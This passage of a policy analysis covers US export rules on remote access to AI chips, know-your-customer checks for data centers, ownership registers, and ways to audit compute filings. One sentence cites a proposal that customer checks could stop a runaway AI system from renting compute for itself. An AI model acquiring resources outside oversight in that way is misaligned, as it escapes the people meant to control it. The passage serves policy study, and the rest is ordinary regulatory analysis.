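| 20,000 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No |

BIS will decide applications under the new section case by case. It presumes that it will deny most direct sales to Chinese companies, except for some less powerful chips, as the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under the rules as written, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent a chip than to buy it.

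### Customers of customers

The rule also covers indirect access, so using an unrestricted company as an intermediary doesn't remove the need for a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three situations from the rule's preamble: the data center's customer may be training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or merely providing models to one.

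Providing models is by far the widest of these. Suppose a Singapore developer trains a chatbot on 5,000 H100s in Thailand and sells a subscription to a bank in Shanghai. The developer has no Chinese owners and the bank never uses the chips for training, yet the data center's supplier may need a license. It isn't clear whether all 5,000 chips would count toward the threshold or only the few that run the chatbot for the bank.

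Data centers count as one if they are connected, even if only digitally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest.

It is harder to tell whether an operator must add together the compute of different customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each has about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the rule unclear on this point. Katten advises tracking compute by customer group, which would count the two companies separately. If customers count separately, an operator can ignore the owners of anyone who rents fewer than 758 H100s, but if they all count together, it needs to know who owns even a customer with 50.

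### New uses for old chips

A data center can also need a license long after its chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the machines don't move and the operator doesn't change. The duty to get a license falls on whoever has the hardware at the time, including a company that took no part in importing it. American operators of foreign data centers are not exempt.

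Data centers that served restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, which it doesn't define. WilmerHale thinks BIS has the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind.

### The exemption for recommender systems

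No license is needed for computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", a program that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. BIS considers these systems, which online shops and social media companies run, less dangerous than other uses of advanced chips. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, software or other new content. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could therefore probably use the exemption for the program that selects TikTok's videos but not for a chatbot.

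A supplier that relies on the exemption has to file information with BIS, including the customer's name, the TPP the customer receives and the checks the supplier made. This is one of the few ways the government learns a remote customer's name without a license application. But "exclusively used" is a strict condition. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, so a provider that cannot read its customer's programs has to rely on what the customer says about their use.

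Katten also found that one passage in the preamble contradicts the exemption. It allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requires a license, which would make the exemption pointless for them. The firm recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### What the seller has to ask

A note to section 744.24 contains the ownership checks. To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. BIS says this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

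The check is broader than the license requirement. Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The check covers "any" ownership, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary gives no minimum percentage. The check would therefore identify a Singapore company with a 2 percent shareholder in Shanghai, even though that company would not normally be restricted. A company owned personally by a Chinese citizen would not normally be restricted either, if it has no parent company and its headquarters really are in Singapore.

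Lawyers already disagree about that second company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering customers owned or controlled by individuals in the listed countries. Most other law firms say it depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, which matches the preamble's wording. Their reading is probably right, but a seller who discovers an individual owner in one of those countries would be wise to ask who directs the company before shipping.

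If a data center refuses to answer or can't, BIS treats that as a warning sign and presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt or apply for a license. This leaves a seller with no information worse off than one who asked and got a reassuring answer, whereas ignorance is usually an advantage.

Sellers that ship without a license must also tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use requires permission from BIS, according to Katten. The notice makes it harder for an operator that takes on a new customer to claim it didn't know the rule, but the seller doesn't have to check on the operator afterward.

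### Monthly reports for five countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have a further restriction because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Shipping advanced chips to any of them now requires a license whatever their purpose. (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception for approved companies.)

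The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter files monthly reports under section 743.10. National Law Review (2026) lists their contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
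- the quantity and the date

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. A shipment on Friday, 29 January 2027, would have to appear in the report due the next Monday.

The reports therefore concern the recipients that BIS trusts most, and officials learn from them only what has already happened. For everyone else in those countries, BIS receives a license application before the chips leave, so officials can ask questions and refuse the license.

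RiCloud AI has its headquarters in California and its parent in Shenzhen, so if it opened a data center in Malaysia, it would appear to meet the first half of the exemption's test, "headquartered in the United States". An older license requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent should still stop the chip shipment, because the exemption doesn't displace other controls. If the seller missed that requirement, it would still have to name the Shenzhen parent in its monthly report.

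### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells 2,000 H100s to a data center in Malaysia that belongs to an American company. The data center has agreed to rent 1,000 of the chips to a reseller in Singapore, which will rent 800 of those to a Singaporean AI startup. The company register lists one Singaporean man as the startup's only shareholder. Under a private agreement, he holds the shares for a technology company in Shenzhen, which makes all the startup's important decisions.

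Together, the 800 chips have about 12.7 million TPP. The server maker would need a license under section 744.24 if it knew about the company in Shenzhen. Whether it finds out depends on a series of questions.

| Who asks | Whom | What they need to learn | What they can confirm independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Data center | How it checks customers, whether any have owners in restricted countries, and how much compute those customers get | Whether the data center has records of its checks |
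| Data center | Reseller | Who will use the 1,000 chips and who owns them | How many chips the reseller rents |
| Reseller | Startup | Its headquarters, parent and owners, and whether it trains or supplies models for others | The name on the company register |

The startup says it has one owner, a Singaporean. The reseller looks him up in the register, finds that the answers match, and passes the result to the data center, which passes it to the server maker. All three companies have asked the right questions and the server maker's file is complete, but everything they know about the owner comes from the startup, either directly or through a register that repeats what the startup filed.

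The server maker's monthly report to BIS names the server maker, the data center and their ultimate parents, and describes the chips. The reseller and the startup might have to appear as "additional end users", but that phrase may not cover a company that only rents computing time. BIS can also demand the server maker's file, but neither the file nor the report mentions Shenzhen.

Now suppose the startup refuses to identify its owner. The reseller can't answer the data center, the data center can't answer the server maker, and BIS will presume that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker will probably insist that the data center find another customer. Because the presumption works only against customers who don't answer, a startup with something to hide does better with a plausible lie than with silence. Lying has its own risks, as the charges against the Aperia officers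 in Singapore illustrate.

If the startup tells the truth, the server maker can apply for a license, or the startup can give up 43 chips. With the remaining 757, it would have just under 12,000,000 TPP, and the new section would no longer apply unless the data center had other restricted customers. The 50 percent test wouldn't apply either, because the startup uses well under half of the data center.

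In another hypothetical case, a startup rents 700 chips at first and 100 more in June. The server maker's role ended with the delivery and the notice, but the data center operator now needs the license if it knows about the company in Shenzhen. The monthly reports cover shipments, so a change in who rents the chips would not trigger a new one. A reseller that possesses no machines may have no licensing duty of its own, though its contract will probably require it to pass on what it learns. Katten recommends that operators use such contracts to ban resale to restricted companies and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and drop a customer.

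If a Malaysian company owned the data center instead, the server maker would need a license for the shipment in any case. BIS could then ask for the names of the reseller and the startup before approving the license, but it would still have to find the private agreement.

### What sellers don't have to ask

The checks in Section 744.24 cover who owns a customer and what the customer does now, but they include no test for dormant, renamed or newly converted companies. If the tile importer's new owner were Malaysian and the company rented out all 5,000 H100s to local businesses, its supplier could complete the checks without learning that the company had done nothing for three years. Formation dates and abrupt changes of business appear only in BIS's other guidance, as general warning signs.

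The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can rent them without triggering section 744.24. The rule therefore doesn't cover chips that RiCloud AI keeps in an American data center. The United States has more direct authority over such sites than over any in Malaysia, but this rule doesn't require anyone to ask who rents chips there.

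None of the answers are public by default. The server maker has to share its records only if BIS asks for them, and the monthly reports go only to BIS. A bank that wants to know who owns or controls the startup has to find out for itself.

### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

The idea of making compute providers check their customers predates the rule. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed it in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, when US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. Microsoft had suggested something similar.

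Under Egan and Heim's plan, a provider would check any customer whose total computation exceeded a threshold, which the government would revise as training methods improved. The checks would establish that each customer was a real legal entity, which Egan and Heim thought could help prevent a runaway AI system from renting computers for itself. The provider would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched profiles the government considered high-risk. The government could order the provider to refuse some of those customers. Companies that use their own chips might have to keep similar records.

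Opponents of a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese companies argue that it would give up a useful form of control. A seller can't take back an exported chip, but a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut it off at any time. They also argue that a ban would cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own supply. The 2026 rule is not a complete ban, since BIS can license rentals above the threshold and smaller ones need no license under the new section. If BIS refuses nearly every application, however, these objections will apply to the rule almost as strongly.

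In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The identity checks would have implemented a January 2021 executive order about hackers who rent American servers, and the reporting requirement would have implemented Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

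| | Egan and Heim (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) | Rule in force since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Compute providers | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip sellers and foreign data centers |
| Which customers | Those above a threshold of total computation | Foreign customers | Mainly those with links to restricted countries |
| What the government would receive | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on foreign training of certain large models | License applications, some monthly reports, and records on request |
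| Data centers in the United States | Included | Included | Not included |

The 2024 proposal would have filled the gap for American data centers, but not for a Malaysian operator with no ties to an American cloud company, the kind of business the 2026 rule mainly addresses.

Customer checks became part of chip licensing shortly before the November rule. A January policy in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for exporting certain chips to China itself, including that the recipient use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized parties from gaining remote access. A buyer in China accepts that duty to get a license, whereas the November rule calls for similar checks from data centers whose suppliers may never apply for one.

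### Whether renting out a computer is an export

BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export dates from a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies have relied on that advice ever since.

BIS now avoids the problem by regulating the hardware. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and to restrict end uses that threaten national security. Requiring a license for chips that a seller knows will serve a prohibited use is an ordinary application of those powers. Calling it a "transfer" when a data center accepts a new customer is a much bolder step, and the part of the rule a court is most likely to strike down, because the chips don't move and may not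 change hands.

BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act may weaken its claim that it already had authority to issue the rule. The bill would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud services. Congress described it as an expansion of BIS's authority, which implies that BIS didn't already have that power. WilmerHale concludes that it's unclear whether current law supports every aspect of the rule. BIS could reply that an agency may ask for explicit authority to avoid litigation without conceding that it has none.

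The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by mid-November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS's claim that section 744.23 has made some rentals illegal since 2023 is harder to defend. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS encourages companies that violated the section to report themselves, but its claim also discourages disclosure. An operator whose main customer is Chinese has until 17 February to obtain a license, and its application would describe an arrangement that BIS may already regard as a violation. The operator might prefer to drop the customer and say nothing, and then BIS would never learn who had been using the chips.

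### Supporters, governments and banks

BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to make restrictions on remote access match those on physical shipments. The argument is that stopping a chip shipment to Shanghai achieves little if a Chinese company can train the same model on chips in Johor. BIS also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

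Industry lawyers mainly complain that companies can't easily obtain the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous because operators may need to know what their customers' own customers do, and existing contracts may give them no right to ask. The firm calls the rule the largest expansion of controls on advanced computing under the current Trump administration. Katten is less concerned about projects in places such as Europe, where operators can still buy American hardware for ordinary customers, but it advises particular care with resellers that won't identify their clients.

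Singapore and Malaysia, two of the five countries, have responded differently. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce US export controls but doesn't want anyone to use the country to evade them, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*. He promised very tough action against companies that break Singapore's own laws. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the two governments share their data, Malaysian officials could compare those figures with what suppliers tell BIS. Both countries have a reason to cooperate, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions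 and tighter chip licensing under the rule.

Banks have reacted faster than either government. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks are asking data center clients who uses their chips and want proof that the clients comply, according to people quoted in NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. The banks are focusing on neoclouds and have also questioned private equity firms. OCBC, one of the Singaporean banks, expects no serious problems because most of its lending in the sector is to American hyperscalers. The Insider reports that lenders froze work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips intended for ByteDance.

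A bank has more leverage than a chip seller to get answers from an operator, because the seller loses most of its leverage on delivery, while a borrower has to satisfy its bank for years. NDTV Profit notes that some older loans may turn out to breach their terms, which could leave the banks with losses. That risk may also give banks a reason not to ask too closely about loans they have already made.

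## Checking the disclosures and deciding who can see them

Like chip sellers, the banks now questioning data center clients rely mostly on what those clients tell them. Registers of company owners have the same problem, and researchers have studied them long enough to show which checks find false answers. The United States built the largest such register and is now preparing to delete most of it.

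### The fate of the Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to tell FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control over them. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered about 32.6 million companies. According to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the Act exempted 23 categories of company. Most of these, such as banks and insurers, already reported to another regulator.

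In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Companies formed abroad but registered to do business in a US state still had to report their owners, except American ones. GAO found that this exempted more than 99 percent of the companies previously covered and left about 20,000. It recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gap, but the Treasury disagreed.

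The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that the department would delete the information Americans had already reported. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by then, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. FinCEN plans to delete them in a single sweep. The sweep won't cover anything filed after 10 February 2027, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues' *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

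The Treasury argues that the rule cost law-abiding small businesses billions of dollars a year and gave investigators little of value. It also points out that banks still have to ask corporate customers who owns them. GAO replies that not all transactions go through banks, and that a bank asks when a company opens an account, which can be long after the founders have sold the company. GAO also found no analysis in the 2025 rule supporting the claim that the data had little value.

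The register was too new for anyone to settle that dispute. In a 2024 trial, about 100 federal staff ran 1,700 searches in roughly six months, when fewer than one company in five had filed, according to Open Ownership's *comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule 2025* (2025). The average of 17 searches per person suggests that investigators wanted the data, but it doesn't show how many cases the data helped to solve.

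The Act itself is still law. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). A later administration could therefore restore reporting without going back to Congress, and Hunton's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes that the government has acknowledged this possibility in court.

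Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) calls the law nearly useless now that 99.9 percent of businesses are exempt. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, the states argue that Congress never authorized so broad an exemption, that the Treasury did not justify it adequately, and that deleting the records would be unlawful. Two county prosecutors filed a similar suit in November, and both cases were pending late that month. The deletion is more urgent because a court can reinstate the reporting duty later but can't recover erased records.

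### What a US-formed chip company must report

For now, a company formed in the United States can hold any number of AI chips without telling FinCEN who owns it. Aivres does not have to file, despite its Chinese parent, because the exemption depends only on where the company was formed.

A foreign company can use the same exemption by forming an American subsidiary. A Singapore cloud company that registers its own branch in Texas must report its non-American owners, but if it forms a Texas subsidiary to hold the same chips, the subsidiary doesn't have to report anything. The states make this argument in their lawsuit, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*.

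State records fill little of the gap. GAO examined the five states with the most company filings. California, Florida and Texas collect the name or address of a limited liability company's manager or member, who may not be the beneficial owner. Delaware collects neither, but it requires the agent who forms the company to verify the customer's identity and keep a contact person on file. New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so the federal exemption limits it to companies formed abroad. If a court overturned the exemption, the state law would presumably cover more companies again.

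Banks are also checking less often. In February 2026 FinCEN allowed them to identify a corporate customer's owners when the customer opens its first account, and to check again only if new facts cast doubt on the earlier answer or the bank's own risk procedures require it. If the tile importer in the earlier example kept its old bank, its new owner could open another account there without automatically triggering a check. A $20 million deposit into a company that had been inactive for three years should still prompt the bank to check who owns it.

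### Asking for an anonymous company by email

Ownership disclosure rules depend on someone asking for proof. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes an experiment that tested whether firms that set up companies for clients ask for it. International standards require these firms to identify the real owner. The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,456 emails in their names to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, asking to set up a company confidentially. They randomly varied the customer's profile. A low-risk customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, while others showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing, or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

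In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none. The table gives results for some of the profiles. The researchers did not grade refusals for compliance, and the table counts every reply they did grade as an offer.

| Firms and customer profile | Emails | No reply | Offers | Offers that required proper identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
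| Outside the US, low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 492 | 43% |
| Outside the US, corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 163 | 40% |
| Outside the US, terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 135 | 48% |
| Outside the US, extra payment | 381 | 50% | 144 | 38% |
| US, low risk | 829 | 73% | 108 | 3% |
| US, corruption risk | 533 | 78% | 63 | 2% |
| US, terrorism risk | 557 | 82% | 42 | 5% |

Risky customers received fewer replies, but the firms that made an offer were about as careless with a likely corrupt official as with anyone else. The difference between countries was much larger. Only three of the 108 American firms that made the low-risk customer an offer asked for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were the strictest, and the researchers found it three times as hard to get an untraceable company there as in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related study of 1,639 firms by Allred, Findley and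 colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied less than those in developing countries.

*Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) reports almost no relationship between how international assessors had rated a country's rules and how firms there behaved. The experiment measured only what firms wrote in emails, and some might have asked for a passport later, before completing the paperwork. That could explain part of the low figures, but not the gap between tax havens and the United States.

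Stricter laws do not appear to have helped much. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the first round with one from 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules. Their preliminary results show no improvement worldwide and possibly a decline. Encouragingly, offshore centers, which had come under the most pressure to reform, had already done better than other countries in the first round.

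Banks have more to lose than firms that register companies, so they might check more carefully. To test this, for *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and approached the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and fewer replies. But about a third of the banks that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so a customer could have satisfied them with a hired director's passport.

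A compute regulator could use the same technique. The November 2026 export rule relies on data centers and resellers to question their customers. Officials could pose as a startup with a vague parent company, ask fifty resellers for 800 H100s, and count how many ask who owns the startup. The test would take little more than staff time and would show how resellers behave, which officials couldn't learn from reading compliance manuals.

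### False and missing entries in the UK register

Since 2016 the United Kingdom has required companies to report their "persons with significant control", mainly people with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. Anyone can search the entries for free. But for years the registrar, Companies House, had to accept almost any form that was filled in completely.

In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness analyzed the register and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. Many of these ages probably came from adults typing the wrong year of birth, but the five people look more like people hired to lend their names. Both problems were easy to find once outsiders could download the data, and Companies House could have run the same searches itself.

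Missing entries are a separate problem. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) studied a newer register of foreign companies that own British property and found that the public could not identify the beneficial owner of 71 percent of the properties. Most of these gaps came from the design of the law, such as its treatment of trusts, rather than from companies breaking it. An SPV that holds chips through a trust could leave the same gap in a compute register unless the rule covers trustees and beneficiaries.

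A 2023 law gave Companies House the power to question and reject filings. From 18 November 2025, new directors and new persons with significant control also had to verify their identity, usually by matching their face to a passport or driving license online. People already in these roles received staggered deadlines over the following year.

Verification should make it much harder to register infants, invented people and strangers whose names were used without permission, but it doesn't establish that the verified person owns the shares. The Singaporean man in the earlier example of a shipment to Malaysia, who held a startup's shares for a company in Shenzhen, would pass because he is who he claims to be. The transition year has only just ended, so there is little evidence yet of how verification has affected the accuracy of ownership entries. To measure this, Companies House would need to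 pick companies at random and investigate who directs each one, because the number of people verified doesn't show whether the entries are accurate.

### Ways to check a compute filing

A regulator of AI compute has an advantage over Companies House in checking disclosures, because its filers hold large machines that other parties have sold, shipped, powered and financed. The table compares six checks. The costs are rough estimates for one holder, assuming the regulator has legal access to the records.

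| Check | Likely cost | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Minutes and a few dollars | The named person exists and took part in the filing | That the person acts for someone else |
| Foreign company registers | Hours to several days, with fees and translation | Registered parents, directors and former names | Private agreements and false entries |
| Customs records | Hours | Goods of a declared type and value went to a named recipient | False labels and later movements |
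| Power-connection records | Hours | How many chips the site could run, and often who guarantees the bill | The type of chip and who uses it |
| Leases and loan agreements | A few days of a lawyer's time | Who may use, reassign or seize the chips | Side agreements |
| Chip serial numbers | Minutes for a database search, days for a site visit | Which machines were at the site on a given date | Who uses them remotely |

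Foreign registers are worth searching even when the filer looks American, as RiCloud AI does, but a match adds little evidence if the same person supplied both entries.

Power records give a quick check on the number of chips a company reports. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000 chips in the five-company example need about 25.5 megawatts, or 31 with another fifth added for cooling. If the SPV reported all 20,000 at a site with a 10-megawatt connection, at most about 6,500 could run at full power, and the rest must be idle, at another site or nonexistent. A large connection with few reported chips is weaker evidence of misreporting because developers often reserve power years in advance.

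Serial numbers provide the most specific evidence, and an inspector can check just a sample of them. The 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers. Suppose a tenth of those servers have been secretly removed from the site, and the inspector picks serial numbers at random from the filing. The chance that the first *n* servers picked are all present is about 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29, so checking 29 servers gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent have been removed, the inspector needs to check about 280. The inspector has to choose the servers, and should read each serial number electronically from the machine, since anyone can copy a label.

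These records are most useful together. The manufacturer, the customs broker, the electricity company and the lender each keep records for their own purposes, so a holder that lies about its chips has to keep the lie consistent with all their records.

The same records help much less with hidden owners, because a hired shareholder can sign genuine documents. Open Ownership notes that international standards give countries three ways to deal with such nominees: requiring them to disclose their role, licensing them or banning them. A regulator can also ask who paid for the shares, who can sign for the bank account and who negotiated the lease. In the Malaysian example, the answers would probably lead to Shenzhen. These questions take an investigator days or weeks, so it makes sense to save them for companies that have already failed a quicker check.

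### Who should be able to read the filings

EU rules on who may see ownership registers have changed twice. A 2015 directive opened the registers to people with a "legitimate interest", and a 2018 directive opened them to everyone. On 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down general public access in a case that a company, Sovim, and a business owner had brought against Luxembourg's register. The court held that fighting money laundering can justify serious intrusions on privacy, but that letting an unlimited number of people look up, copy and keep facts about someone's wealth went further than strictly necessary. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days or weeks.

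The court accepted that journalists and anti-money-laundering groups have a legitimate interest. A directive of May 2024 wrote this into law and added academics and people who want to rule out a link to money laundering before doing business with a company. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt these access rules. Journalists, anti-money-laundering groups and academics can also see past owners, including those of companies dissolved in the previous five years, so they could trace a holder that had since closed.

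A compute register could use any of three levels of access:

| | Regulator only | Regulator, sellers and lenders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice an error | Officials | Also companies about to risk money on the filer | Also reporters, competitors and neighbors |
| Main advantage | Companies can report sensitive details | One filing replaces many questionnaires | Outsiders can check the regulator as well as the filer |
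| Main weakness | Errors last if officials don't look | Sellers could learn about rivals' customers | Exposes people and business plans |
| Closest precedent | New York's LLC database | The EU's rule for prospective business partners | The UK register |

Keeping the filings secret would deny businesses and reporters useful information. While the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, sellers and lenders who might have dealt with its affiliates could not see what officials knew. If the Chinese loan records had been confidential, reporters could not have traced the servers listed in them.

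Sellers don't need to read a whole filing, however. A seller could enter the parent and owners that a customer has named, and the register could return only "match" or "no match". Sellers could then check the answers they need under the 2026 export rule without seeing anyone else's. A seller might try to discover a rival's owners by guessing names, so the register should require the customer's consent and log every search.

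It is probably best to set access separately for each item. The public could see the holder's current and former names, its ultimate parent and the parent's country. Those are facts about companies, and the EU ruling was mainly about private individuals. Sellers and lenders could check owners' names with the customer's consent. Only the regulator would see serial numbers, loan terms and tenants' shares of capacity.

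### Data centers whose users nobody will name

Neighbors of a planned data center often can't even learn the name of the company that will use it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Google had negotiated tax breaks in Midlothian, Texas, through a company called Sharka. Developers give projects code names and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities that had or expected data centers.

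Companies have a commercial reason to hide their identity when buying land. If people learn that Google wants a field, the price goes up and competitors can work out where Google plans to expand. That reason mostly disappears once the company has an option to buy the land at a fixed price, which it usually gets before the council votes on a permit.

In Tucson, Arizona, secrecy may have hurt the developer. Officials in Pima County, which includes the city, had signed a nondisclosure agreement for a campus called Project Blue. In 2025 reporters found a county memo that named Amazon Web Services as the intended user. That August the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land. Residents also objected to the campus's use of water and power, so the council might have voted the same way if the user had been named openly. Pima County's chief prosecutor is now one of the two suing to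 save the federal ownership records.

Lawmakers in several states have introduced bills to limit these agreements or to require developers to name the user before a vote. Statewide rules have an advantage over local ones, because if only one county requires the name, it may lose the project to a neighboring county. Electricity companies can also find out who the user is. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has required large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, and to prove that they can afford it. A shell company with no assets would need a guarantor, which will often be the intended user or its parent.

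A name given at the permit stage can go out of date when a lease ends or the user rents the site to someone else. A permit or power contract should require the owner to report any new main tenant, such as one that takes more than a quarter of the capacity. If the tenant is a reseller, its customers would still be unknown.

### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is the objection with the most legal weight, since the EU court accepted it. It applies mainly to publication, and much less to a confidential filing that officials can search under supervision. A few owners will have reason to fear kidnapping or extortion, but the UK already lets people at serious risk keep their details off the public register. A compute register would also cover far fewer people than the American one did.

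Trade secrets are harder to protect. Competitors who saw a filing that lists a developer's leases would learn when its next large training run could begin. Even if the regulator kept the filing confidential, an official could leak it or leave to work for a competitor. The regulator can leave prices off the form, publish capacity only in broad bands, and delay publication by a year. None of this helps if the regulator collects more than it needs, so each item on the form should be needed for a specific check.

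Operators also worry that a list of sites would help saboteurs and thieves. A 300-megawatt data center is visible from the road and appears in planning records, so hiding its address achieves little. But a national database that combined addresses, serial numbers, power connections and tenants would be far more useful to an attacker than any one of those records. The regulator could limit the damage if someone broke in by keeping serial numbers in a separate system and giving inspectors only the sample of numbers for the site they are visiting.

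The burden on small firms was the Treasury's main reason for abandoning the Corporate Transparency Act, and it was a serious argument when the law covered hair salons. The argument is much weaker for companies with large numbers of chips, because even the tile importer, one of the smaller holders in these examples, would have about $175 million of hardware at $35,000 per chip. Open Ownership suggests forms that show fewer questions to companies with simple structures and fill in whatever the government already knows. A threshold measured in chips would exempt a university department with a few dozen.

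Strict rules could also push companies abroad. Open Ownership warns that exemptions and lax rules shift abuse from one country to another. An investor can register an SPV in a different country in a few days, so a duty that applied only to domestic companies would be easy to avoid. A duty on anyone holding chips in the country, wherever the company was formed, would be much harder to avoid, because the investor would have to move the machines and find another building with 30 megawatts of power. Some investors would still build their next data center abroad. The United States could ask for the same facts about those sites when it licenses the export of the chips, but this would work only while the countries that make the best chips apply similar conditions.
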